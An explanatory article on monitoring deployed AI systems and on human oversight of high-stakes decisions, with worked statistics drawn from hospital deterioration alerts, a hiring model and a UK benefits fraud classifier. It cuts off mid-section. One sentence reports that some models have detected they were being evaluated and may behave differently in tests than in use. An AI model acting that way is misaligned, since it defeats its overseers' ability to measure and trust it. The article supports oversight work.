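# Monitoring AI after deployment and human oversight of high-stakes decisions

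## What post-deployment monitoring and human oversight are

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated measurement of an AI system in use, to learn whether it still works as intended. Human oversight is any arrangement that gives people the task and the power to catch, correct or stop the system's errors. Organisations rely on both when AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, which strongly affect a person's health, income, work or rights, such as a diagnosis, a job rejection or the refusal of a benefit. Monitoring tracks rates and trends across many cases, while oversight often involves a reviewer checking individual outputs before or after they take effect.

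Post-deployment monitoring and human oversight involve several parties. A provider builds or sells the system, a deployer uses it, reviewers check its output, and the results affect someone else.

### Three systems, from input to decision

On a general hospital ward, nurses and doctors look after many patients at once and can miss the first signs that a patient is getting worse. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells the Epic Deterioration Index, a model meant to help them notice. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, described how Stanford Hospital introduced it in four medical units during 2021. Every 15 minutes, the model used 31 clinical measures from a patient's record to score, from 0 to 100, the risk that the patient would need a rapid response team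 or intensive care, suffer a cardiac arrest, or die. When the score reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician received an alert with instructions to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. They did not have to take any particular action. In this example, Epic is the provider, Stanford is the deployer, the nurse and physician are the reviewers, and the patient is the person affected.

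The recruitment case is a hypothetical example that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses to illustrate a general framework for oversight. Job applicants record videos of themselves answering interview questions. One software module transcribes the answers, and another, which its developers trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's suitability from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager reads the rating but is free to ignore it when deciding whom to invite to an in-person interview. The employer is the deployer, and the example doesn't specify the provider. In the example, poor audio leads to transcription errors, more often when the applicant's first language is not English, and those errors can lower the rating of someone who would do the job well.

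In the benefits case, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is both provider and deployer. It runs Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, and new claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool from December 2025, describes a classifier that the department built to estimate, from live claim data, the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the available information on each high-risk request and approves or declines it, without seeing the score or knowing that a model selected the case. Claimants can appeal against a refusal as they can against any other payment decision. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports a letter to MPs in which DWP's most senior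 official said the model accounted for around 7,000 refusals over three years and a direct saving of less than £5 million.

### Measuring a model's errors

A warning model can flag a patient who stays well, or fail to flag one who gets worse. How often each happens is a matter of counting. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six warning scores over 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. (AgileMD, the company behind one of the competing scores, is among the authors' affiliations, which is a reason for caution about their ranking of the products, less so about the raw counts.) They defined deterioration as death on a ward or direct transfer from a ward to intensive care. For the Epic index, with an alert at any score of 54 or more, their counts work out like this:

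| | Patient deteriorated | Patient did not deteriorate | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8,967 | 29,029 | 37,996 |
| No alert | 7,726 | 317,204 | 324,930 |
| All stays | 16,693 | 346,233 | 362,926 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model flags, here 8,967 of 16,693 (54%). The false alarm rate is the share of uneventful cases that it flags, here 29,029 of 346,233 (8%). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 8,967 of 37,996 (24%). Precision is low despite the low false alarm rate because deterioration is rare. Uneventful cases are so numerous that flagging 8% of them produces more than three false alarms for every correct alert. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, since a model that never raised an alert would be correct for 95% of stays.

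The figures also depend on the alert threshold. If the hospitals had set it at 41 instead of 54, the index would have caught 82% of the deteriorations, but it would have flagged a third of all stays, and precision would have fallen to 11%. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides how much work the reviewers get. A quoted sensitivity also means little without knowing what was counted. When Edelson and colleagues scored single readings against the following 24 hours, rather than whole stays, sensitivity at the threshold of 54 was 24% instead of 54%.

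Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% turn out positive. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) checked the calibration of AgileMD's score in live use at 21 hospitals. Predicted and observed rates agreed closely at low scores, but at high scores more patients deteriorated than the model predicted. A model can rank patients well and still be miscalibrated, which misleads anyone who reads its score as a probability. The "percent fit" in the recruitment example cannot be calibrated until the employer says what event it is supposed to predict.

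### Why a test before release is not enough

A developer can calculate all these figures in advance from past records, but those records differ from live data in ways that are easy to overlook. Churpek and colleagues took 162,335 hospital stays in which their model had run in real time and recalculated the scores from stored data. The live system had produced about 12% more scores, with a higher average (53 against 49), and had distinguished between patients slightly less well. They suggest that staff had since corrected some entries and backdated some vital signs, making the stored data tidier than what the model had received live. A test on stored data alone would not have revealed this small loss in performance.

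A model's performance also varies between hospitals. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the Epic index, Edelson and colleagues found values from 0.73 to 0.86 across the seven campuses of a single health system. Stanford checked the index on 6,232 of its own patients before using it and found that, at a score of 65, precision and sensitivity were both about 20%. At Yale New Haven, the same threshold would have caught 30% of deteriorations, though the two studies define the event differently. Conditions at a single site also change over time, which changes the data or their relation to the outcome, a problem statisticians call drift.

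A model's effect also depends on the people who receive its output. Gallo and colleagues estimated that for patients right at the threshold, the Stanford alert cut the risk of an emergency escalation of care by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1. That is a striking result for a score with 20% sensitivity, but it reflects the combined effect of the model, the alert and the bedside meeting. Testing the model alone could not have predicted it or ruled it out.

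Generative AI, which produces text or images, adds its own difficulties. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such a system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

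### What monitoring covers

Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is in "at least partial working operation". They define monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. This covers both daily automated checks and one-off field studies. They limit the term to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes studies of the wider economy or of how fast AI spreads.

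NIST derived six categories of monitoring from three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and its short summary, *New Report*, pairs each with a guiding question. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended. In the Stanford case, that would include how many alerts precede a real deterioration. Operational monitoring checks whether the service is consistent, for instance whether scores still arrive every 15 minutes. Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system, such as whether nurses and physicians understand the alert and actually hold the meeting. Security monitoring looks for vulnerability to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring for departures from laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring for wide downstream effects, which NIST sums up as whether the system promotes "human flourishing". NIST acknowledges that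 the categories overlap. The following sections deal mainly with functionality and human factors, because those two bear most directly on whether anybody catches a wrong decision about a patient, an applicant or a claimant.

### Four forms of human oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must watch the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person's presence in the process does not by itself show that oversight is effective. Data protection law and AI law give human involvement their own meanings. In practice, the term "human oversight" covers at least four arrangements, which catch different errors.

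The hiring manager reviews every case, so in principle they can correct both low ratings of good applicants and high ratings of poor ones. But Gaube and colleagues note that a wrong rating may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and limited time for checking.

Stanford and DWP have people review only flagged cases. This saves much labour, but the reviewer doesn't see the cases the model fails to flag. In the table above, a reviewer who responds to alerts can recognise the 29,029 false alarms but cannot find the 7,726 missed patients through those alerts. DWP says that a human always decides, and calls this the "ultimate safeguard". This is true of the requests the model refers, but the department automatically approves requests that no fraud control picks out, typically on the same day. The human decision therefore protects claimants from a wrongful refusal but does little about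 fraud that the model misses.

Review on appeal starts only when the affected person objects, after the harm has begun. It can correct a wrongly refused advance payment, but it misses mistakes in the person's favour, such as money paid in error, because nobody appeals against them.

Supervising the whole system is a different job that other people usually do. In the recruitment example, a technician watches a dashboard of benchmarks and fairness measures, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment. Gaube and colleagues call these systemic and compliance oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs. The hiring manager may disregard one applicant's rating, while the technician and compliance officers may switch the rating module off for everyone. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles for the hiring case, they noticed that splitting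 the work could lead two designated overseers to each leave a problem to the other.

### How the two safeguards depend on each other

Monitoring a model requires knowing which of its outputs were right, and often the only available evidence is a reviewer's decision. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, bases its statistics on such decisions. The department counts a referral as correct if the employee declined the advance. It also sends employees a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, because otherwise it would learn nothing about the fraud that the model misses.

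Pooling the decisions in this way revealed disparities between groups. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 for review 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, yet staff declined the older group's referred requests only 0.58 times as often. The mismatch was far larger for people over 65, though they made up just 0.1% of the data. The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, but staff refused the two groups' referred requests at almost the same rate. Non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely to wait, typically an extra day, for a request that staff went on to approve. An employee reviewing one request at a time could not have noticed these disparities, and employees at DWP do not even know that a model sent them the request. The department judged the concerns "minimal" and kept the model running, but ordered its retraining.

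Inspecting the model's inputs might not have exposed the pattern either. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), a UK watchdog for citizens' rights, reported that classified information from DWP had satisfied it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. If that was already true in 2024–25, the difference must have come through other characteristics of the claims that are correlated with nationality.

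When a model is judged against reviewers' decisions, an employee who wrongly declines an honest request that the model flagged adds to the model's recorded successes. By hiding the score, DWP at least prevents the most obvious form of this problem, in which the employee declines because the model flagged the case and the refusal then counts as proof that the model was right.

Reviewers need the results of monitoring just as much. A nurse at the bedside cannot tell from one patient that three in four alerts are false, so somebody has to count them and tell the ward. In the recruitment example, the technician and the hiring manager need to share what they know. The technician's dashboard may show that ratings have slipped for one group of applicants without showing why. The hiring manager who has just compared a garbled transcript with a clear answer knows the cause, but not how many other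 applicants it has affected.

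## Statistical methods for detecting a decline in performance

A developer can report a model's error rate on past data, but the organisation that uses the model needs to know whether that rate still holds. The most direct check is to compare predictions with labels, which are the true outcomes, such as whether a patient got worse or a claim was fraudulent. Labels cost money and often arrive late or not at all, so statisticians have also developed methods that need few or none. Some detect changes in the model's inputs or predictions, while others estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. Both approaches depend on assumptions about what kind of drift has occurred.

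### Three kinds of drift

Let X be what a model receives about a case, such as a patient's age and blood results, and Y the outcome it predicts. P(X) is the mix of cases, P(Y) is how common each outcome is, and P(Y|X) is how likely an outcome is for a case with given characteristics. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, use these terms to define three kinds of drift. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y), the mix of cases with each outcome, does not. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. The medical examples below are theirs, while the hiring and benefits examples are hypothetical.

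| | Medicine | Hiring | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A model that learned from elderly patients now serves younger ones | A new job site brings in more recent graduates | Layoffs bring in claimants with higher past earnings |
| Label shift | An outbreak makes a disease more common | Higher pay attracts more people who would do the job well | A gang files many fraudulent claims of a familiar kind |
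| Concept drift | A new guideline changes the diagnosis for patients with the same features | Applicants read out answers from a chatbot, so a fluent answer predicts less | Fraudsters learn which details trigger a review and change them |

Real changes often combine the three types. Label shift, for instance, also alters P(Y|X). During an outbreak, a patient with a cough is more likely to have the disease than a patient with the same cough was a year earlier.

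The remedy depends partly on the kind of drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that after a label shift, an organisation can often adjust the model's probabilities or threshold to the new base rate without retraining. Concept drift is harder to repair because the model has learned a relationship that no longer holds. Covariate shift may do no harm, and can even raise accuracy if the new cases are easy.

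### Tracking errors with control charts

An organisation with a steady supply of labels can use a Shewhart chart, a method from factory quality control. The chart plots a measure such as the weekly error rate and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside set limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the baseline. Suppose 20% of a model's alerts were wrong when a hospital approved it, and staff now check 100 alerts a week. Chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, so the upper limit is 32%. If the true rate rises to 26%, most weekly figures will still fall below the limit. The chart treats each week separately, so a small but lasting rise can go unnoticed for months.

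The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the small excesses. Its rule for detecting a rise is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

Here xₜ is the latest reading, μ₀ is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum grows whenever a reading exceeds the baseline by more than k and shrinks otherwise. It never drops below zero, so a long good spell can't build up credit that hides a later decline. The alarm comes when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. With μ₀ = 0.20, k = 0.02 and h = 0.16, five weeks at around 26% might look like this:

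| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were wrong (xₜ) | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Cumulative sum (Sₜ) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

No single week reaches the Shewhart limit of 0.32, but the sum passes 0.16 in week 5.

A lower threshold h brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. Statisticians therefore describe a chart by its average run length, which is the average number of readings before a false alarm, and by its delay in raising an alarm after a real change. *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit for clinical risk models, reports both for a CUSUM that tracks the gap in error rates between patient groups, though it describes this as an "initial probe" and not a validated clinical tool.

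The same chart works for other measures. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies it to a model's sensitivity in under-represented groups, using simulated batches of cases. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts it to show whether and when a model stops being well calibrated.

### How many labels a test needs

How quickly all these methods detect a decline depends on the supply of labels. Suppose a model that flags cases for review had a precision of 0.80 when the deployer approved it, and the deployer now wants to know whether precision has fallen to 0.70.

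Each flag is either right or wrong, so the number of correct flags among n cases follows a binomial distribution, which is close to a normal curve when n is large enough. Suppose the deployer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if precision is still 0.80, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if it has fallen to 0.70. The number of labelled cases required is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / (0.80 − 0.70)]² ≈ 109.

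The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% detection rate. The deployer would raise an alarm if about 80 or fewer of the 109 flags proved correct. Collecting the 109 labelled cases at five a week takes 22 weeks, and the test would still miss one in five real declines.

Smaller declines take far more cases to detect. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 takes about 418 cases, or 84 weeks. If a group makes up only a tenth of the flagged cases, the deployer will wait more than four years for the 109 labels it needs to detect a ten-point fall in that group alone. The calculation also treats the original 0.80 as exact, so the deployer needs still more cases if that figure came from a small test before release.

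### Looking for changes in the data

Inputs and predictions are available immediately, so an organisation can compare recent ones with a reference sample from before release. Suppose an employer's model uses applicants' years of experience. In the reference sample, 50% had less than two years, 30% had two to five, and 20% had more than five. Among recent applicants, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. This change looks quite different under three common measures.

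The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|,

where F₀(x) and F₁(x) are the shares of reference and recent cases with a value up to x. Just below two years the shares are 50% and 40%, so D is at least 0.10. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm if D exceeds 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀n₁)), where n₀ and n₁ are the sample sizes. With 500 applicants in each sample the limit is 0.086, and the employer gets an alarm. With 50,000 in each, a gap of a single percentage point would be enough, whether or not it mattered to anyone.

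The population stability index is close to a standard in credit scoring. It sorts cases into bands and compares the recent share pⱼ in each band with the reference share qⱼ:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

For the applicants this gives (−0.10) × ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.063. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change, so the applicants count as stable here even though they set off the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) note that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but that the very large samples common in banking also cast doubt on significance tests.

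Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ) / 2:

JS = ½ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / mⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / mⱼ).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. For the applicants it is about 0.008, which is hard to interpret without a threshold. Dolin and colleagues describe how to turn any such measure into a statistical test. The analyst pools the two samples, shuffles which cases count as old and which as new, recalculates the divergence, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are as large as the original one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

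None of these measures shows whether the predictions are right. du Pisanie and colleagues give an example from lending, in which a scorecard treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and runs credit checks on everybody for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry, though nobody has become more likely to default. A stability measure cannot distinguish this from a real change in the customers, so someone has to investigate.

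A hypothetical hospital shows how much an alarm can leave open. Its model flags every patient with a positive blood test. In a reference group of 1,000 patients, 200 are ill and 180 of those test positive, as do 80 of the 800 healthy ones. That makes 260 flags, of which 69% are correct. Later, the number of flags rises to 500 per 1,000 patients. An analyst comparing inputs would certainly notice, but precision could have gone either way:

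- If the mix of patients has changed and a positive test means what it always did, precision is still 69%. This is covariate shift.
- If illness has become more common, and the test still picks up 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, then 500 patients are ill and precision has risen to 90%. This is label shift.
- If the laboratory has switched to a test that produces 240 extra false positives, precision has fallen to 36%. Here the meaning of a positive result has changed, as in concept drift.

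*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, in general, a model's error rate on new inputs can't be determined from old labelled data and new unlabelled data without an assumption about how the data have shifted. The same data are compatible with one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift. A method that is right under one assumption will therefore generally be wrong under the other, and the unlabelled data can't show which assumption holds.

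### A simulated decline without a reliable warning

Performance can also fall while the inputs look the same. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built such a case from a survey of mental health among technology workers. They trained a classifier to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment, and its most important input was whether the condition interfered with the person's work. They then generated artificial respondents and weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, by up to half, as if people had come to see professional help as out of reach. The mix of answers the classifier received stayed the same.

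Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Although it fluctuated from step to step, Lafrance and colleagues estimated that the breaking point came when the link was about 35% weaker than it was originally, with a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 44%.

Monitors that used no labels gave no reliable signal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no significant change in the answers about work interference at any step. A check based on principal component analysis, which looks for unusual combinations of inputs, never raised an alarm. Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded its threshold at 14 of the 21 points measured, but these alarms began when the link was only 5% weaker and precision was still about 0.78. There were no alarms at two later points where precision was below 0.68. With 22 inputs to compare, the largest divergence will often cross a fixed threshold by chance. A simple check of precision that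 used immediate labels first raised an alarm when the link was 15% weaker.

The input monitors were bound to fail because the simulation changed only P(Y|X). The experiment provides little evidence about how often real declines take this form, but it does show that the absence of an alarm from an input monitor doesn't prove that a model still works.

Tests on a model's inputs can miss changes in those inputs. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending by American defendants. A test that examined each variable separately missed a subtle change in the age data, even though the change raised the model's false positive rate.

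### Estimating accuracy without labels

Confidence-based estimation uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate its performance directly. If the probabilities are well calibrated, they also give the chance that each prediction is right. For example, a model might give four patients probabilities of deterioration of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts deterioration for the first three, and its chances of being right are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. It predicts no deterioration for the fourth, and its chance of being right is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The estimated accuracy is the average of these chances, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.75. The estimated precision is the average for the three flagged patients alone, 0.77.

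Now suppose that the hospital introduces a treatment that prevents many deteriorations. Patients like the first three now get worse in only 70%, 60% and 40% of cases, while the rate for patients like the fourth stays the same. The expected accuracy is now (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.60. But the patients' records look the same as before, so the model produces the same four scores, and the estimate is still 0.75. This change is an example of concept drift, and averaging the scores in a different way would not reveal it.

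Covariate shift is more manageable, although it can still make the estimate wrong. A model's probabilities may be well calibrated on average but not for the kind of patient who has become more common. One remedy is to reweight old labelled cases to match the new mix. If a model was right for 80% of patients under 60 and 60% of older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, its expected accuracy falls from 76% to 70%. This works only if accuracy within each age group has stayed the same. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) developed an estimator for this situation and argued that drift detection does not measure the effect on performance. Several of them work at NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software.

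Tests of these estimators have given mixed results. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) compared the simple average with more complex methods on synthetic data under covariate shift. The average often performed best, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a test on artificially altered photographs. Estimates of sensitivity and precision from raw confidence scores were off by about 40 percentage points on average. The best methods were off by 8.5 points, nearly as much as the ten-point fall in the earlier example.

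Another approach is to look at disagreement between models. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that does this and tested it on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records. The monitor is meant to raise an alarm only for shifts that damage performance, and they report few false alarms under harmless shifts. Such methods are useful when labels take months to arrive, but they still rely on assumptions that can't be checked without labels.

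### Repeated tests and false alarms

The 109-case calculation assumes a single test, but monitoring involves testing repeatedly. If nothing has changed, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹²). For 52 weekly tests, the chance is 93%. Monitoring more variables also produces more false alarms. With normally distributed readings, the usual Shewhart limits give a false alarm about once in 370 readings, or about once every 17 days for 22 inputs checked daily.

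A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. But successive tests often reuse much of the same data, and *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that a correction which ignores this dependence is too conservative. Real declines then take longer to detect. The paper proposes a sequential test instead, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone looks at the results. It has three steps:

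1. Before deployment, the analyst estimates the model's error rate from labelled cases and adds a margin for uncertainty. This gives an upper bound, U₀.
2. As new labels arrive, the analyst updates the average error rate since deployment and subtracts a margin to get a lower bound, Lₜ. The margin is wide enough for the bound to hold at all times together, with a probability that the analyst has chosen in advance.
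3. The alarm comes when Lₜ > U₀ + ε, where ε is the largest increase in errors that the organisation will tolerate.

The guarantee against false alarms makes the test slower to raise an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used this kind of test on an image classifier, with one labelled case per time step and noise gradually added to the images. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600, and the test raised an alarm at about step 800. A sequential monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

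Averaging over the whole period since deployment also delays detection, and the delay grows with the model's age. Suppose a model's error rate is 20% for 100 weeks, then jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the running average takes another 100 weeks to reach 25%, and any margin for uncertainty adds to the delay. A CUSUM reacts much sooner because its sum can't fall below zero while the model is performing well. An organisation that wants the sequential guarantee can restart the average at intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

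### The case for separate tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that much of this is missing from clinical practice, where checks on performance tend to be manual and sporadic. They want hospitals to treat monitoring as a set of formal hypothesis tests, and to keep the question of whether the data have changed apart from the question of whether the model has got worse. In the data test, the null hypothesis is that the distribution is the same before and after deployment. In the performance test, it is that

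M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ,

where M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores on some measure, such as accuracy, before and after deployment, and τ is the largest decline that would be clinically acceptable. They add a second performance test against a fixed minimum, since a model can stay close to its starting point and still be below the required standard.

The separation is useful because many changes in data are harmless, and retraining a model after each one would waste effort and could introduce new errors. The tolerance τ prevents trivial differences from triggering alarms when the sample is very large. If a hospital states its acceptable error rates in advance, a regulator can check whether it followed its own procedure. Dolin and colleagues propose another test to find declines that an overall average hides. It looks for changes in which kinds of patients receive correct and incorrect predictions.

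One objection to continual learning, in which the model keeps updating itself as data arrive, is that it needs frequent labels and leaves no stable version to audit. Bayesian change-point detection, which calculates the probability that a change has just occurred, depends on prior assumptions that are hard to set for clinical data.

The order of the tests is a weak point in the proposal. In Dolin and colleagues' workflow, the performance test follows once a data test has found a significant change. One of the data tests, for concept drift, needs labels. A hospital that tested only the inputs to save resources would never reach the performance test in a case like the mental health simulation. Labelling a small random sample at regular intervals is safer, whatever the input monitors show. The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, which is doubtful for patients who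 catch the same infection on the same ward.

### Monitoring free text

Dolin and colleagues leave out language models, whose output is harder to score. A discharge summary, for example, has no single correct version to compare it with. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes monitors for several qualities of generated text, including correctness, relevance, faithfulness to the source material, toxicity and compliance with policy. If a system retrieves documents before it writes an answer, the monitor has to assess the two steps separately to show whether a bad answer came from a missing document or from poor use of the right one. An AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps, may give a correct final answer even though it did something unsafe on the way.

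Organisations usually start by checking a random sample of outputs, which gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate but is an inefficient way to find rare errors. If experts find no serious mistakes in 300 sampled summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. An organisation can look for rare errors more efficiently by also checking outputs that users complained about, as long as it leaves these out of its estimate of the overall rate.

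Experts score each sampled output against a rubric, a written set of criteria with defined grades. For a discharge summary, the criteria might be whether the list of medicines is complete, whether each diagnosis matches the patient's record, and whether a mistake could change the treatment. It helps to have two experts score some of the same summaries. If they often disagree, a small change in the average score may come more from who did the scoring than from the model.

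Expert time is scarce, so organisations also use a second language model to grade outputs. This grader is cheap enough to use on every output, but it makes mistakes. Suppose that 5% of summaries contain a serious error, and that the grader fails 80% of these but also 10% of the summaries without one. It will then fail 13.5% of all summaries, and fewer than a third of those will contain a serious error.

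A small expert-scored sample can correct for the grader's bias. Suppose the grader fails 13.5% of 2,000 summaries. Experts score another 200 from the same period and fail 6% of them, while the grader fails 14% of the same 200. The grader's failure rate is 8 points too high on the summaries the experts scored, so the corrected estimate is 13.5 − 8 = 5.5%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. As long as both samples are random, the correction is right on average even if the grader is poor. A good grader makes the estimate more precise, and the analyst can give less weight to the grades of a very poor one.

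Zhang and colleagues combined this correction with the sequential test and tried it on a small language model answering questions. At each time step, they had one true label and 15 grades from another model. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using the true labels alone. Alarms came sooner with a better grader, after an average of 450 steps with GPT-4.1 and 509 with the weakest grader they tried. These gains are modest, and the questions came from benchmarks with fixed correct answers, whereas experts' scores for clinical summaries would themselves be uncertain.

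An organisation can also put the same questions to a model at intervals to check whether its behaviour has changed. Guan and colleagues cite a study that repeated questions from a radiology examination with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. After several months, the model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that may have been random variation, so a repeated test should include several runs on the same day for comparison. The organisation should check the grader in the same way, because an update to the grader can shift the scores even when the model under review has not changed.

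Few of these arrangements have much evidence from real use. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate the approach or tool in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside the academic literature, including vendors' claims about their own products.

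## When the true outcome is late, missing or changed by the decision

Comparing predictions with labels only works if somebody learns what happened. A patient's outcome may take months to appear, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. When a hospital treats a patient because of a warning, the treatment may prevent the event the model predicted. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 of the 94 sources report trouble with labels that "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action", and eight address some part of the problem.

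### Late outcomes

In their mental health simulation, Lafrance and colleagues also tested what happens when labels arrive late. They assumed the classifier handled 300 people a day, so each step of drift lasted about 1.7 days. Their detector raised an alarm when precision fell more than five percentage points below its starting value.

| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm | Weakening of the link by then |
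|---|---|---|
| None | Step 6 | 15% |
| One week | Step 10 | 25% |
| One month | None in 20 steps | – |
| One year | None in 20 steps | – |

The longer delays are the realistic ones, since it can take months to learn whether someone has sought treatment. But the simulation covers only about 35 days. With a month's delay, the detector had received labels for only the first few steps when the simulation ended, and precision had not fallen in those steps. A longer run would probably have produced an alarm about a month later than with instant labels. The classifier would have handled another 9,000 people in that month, or about 110,000 if the delay were a year.

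Organisations can use an earlier outcome as a substitute, such as a probation review in place of two years' job performance. Naveed and colleagues list the reliability of such substitutes as an open problem. The link between probation reviews and later job performance can change over time, so the employer still has to check that performance once it is known.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can see. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants bail. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome becomes known only if staff screen the case in.

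Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims and investigates the 500 that its model scores highest. It finds fraud in 150, so precision is 30%. Sensitivity also depends on how many of the other 9,500 claims are fraudulent, so the agency can't calculate it from its records. Sensitivity would be 100% if none of those claims were fraudulent, 44% (150 of 340 cases) if 2% were, and 14% (150 of 1,100) if 10% were.

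A tempting shortcut is to count every uninvestigated claim as honest and every rejected applicant as unsuitable. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns against this. It splits the chance of a recorded success into stages:

P(recorded success) = P(seen) × P(advanced | seen) × P(success | seen and advanced).

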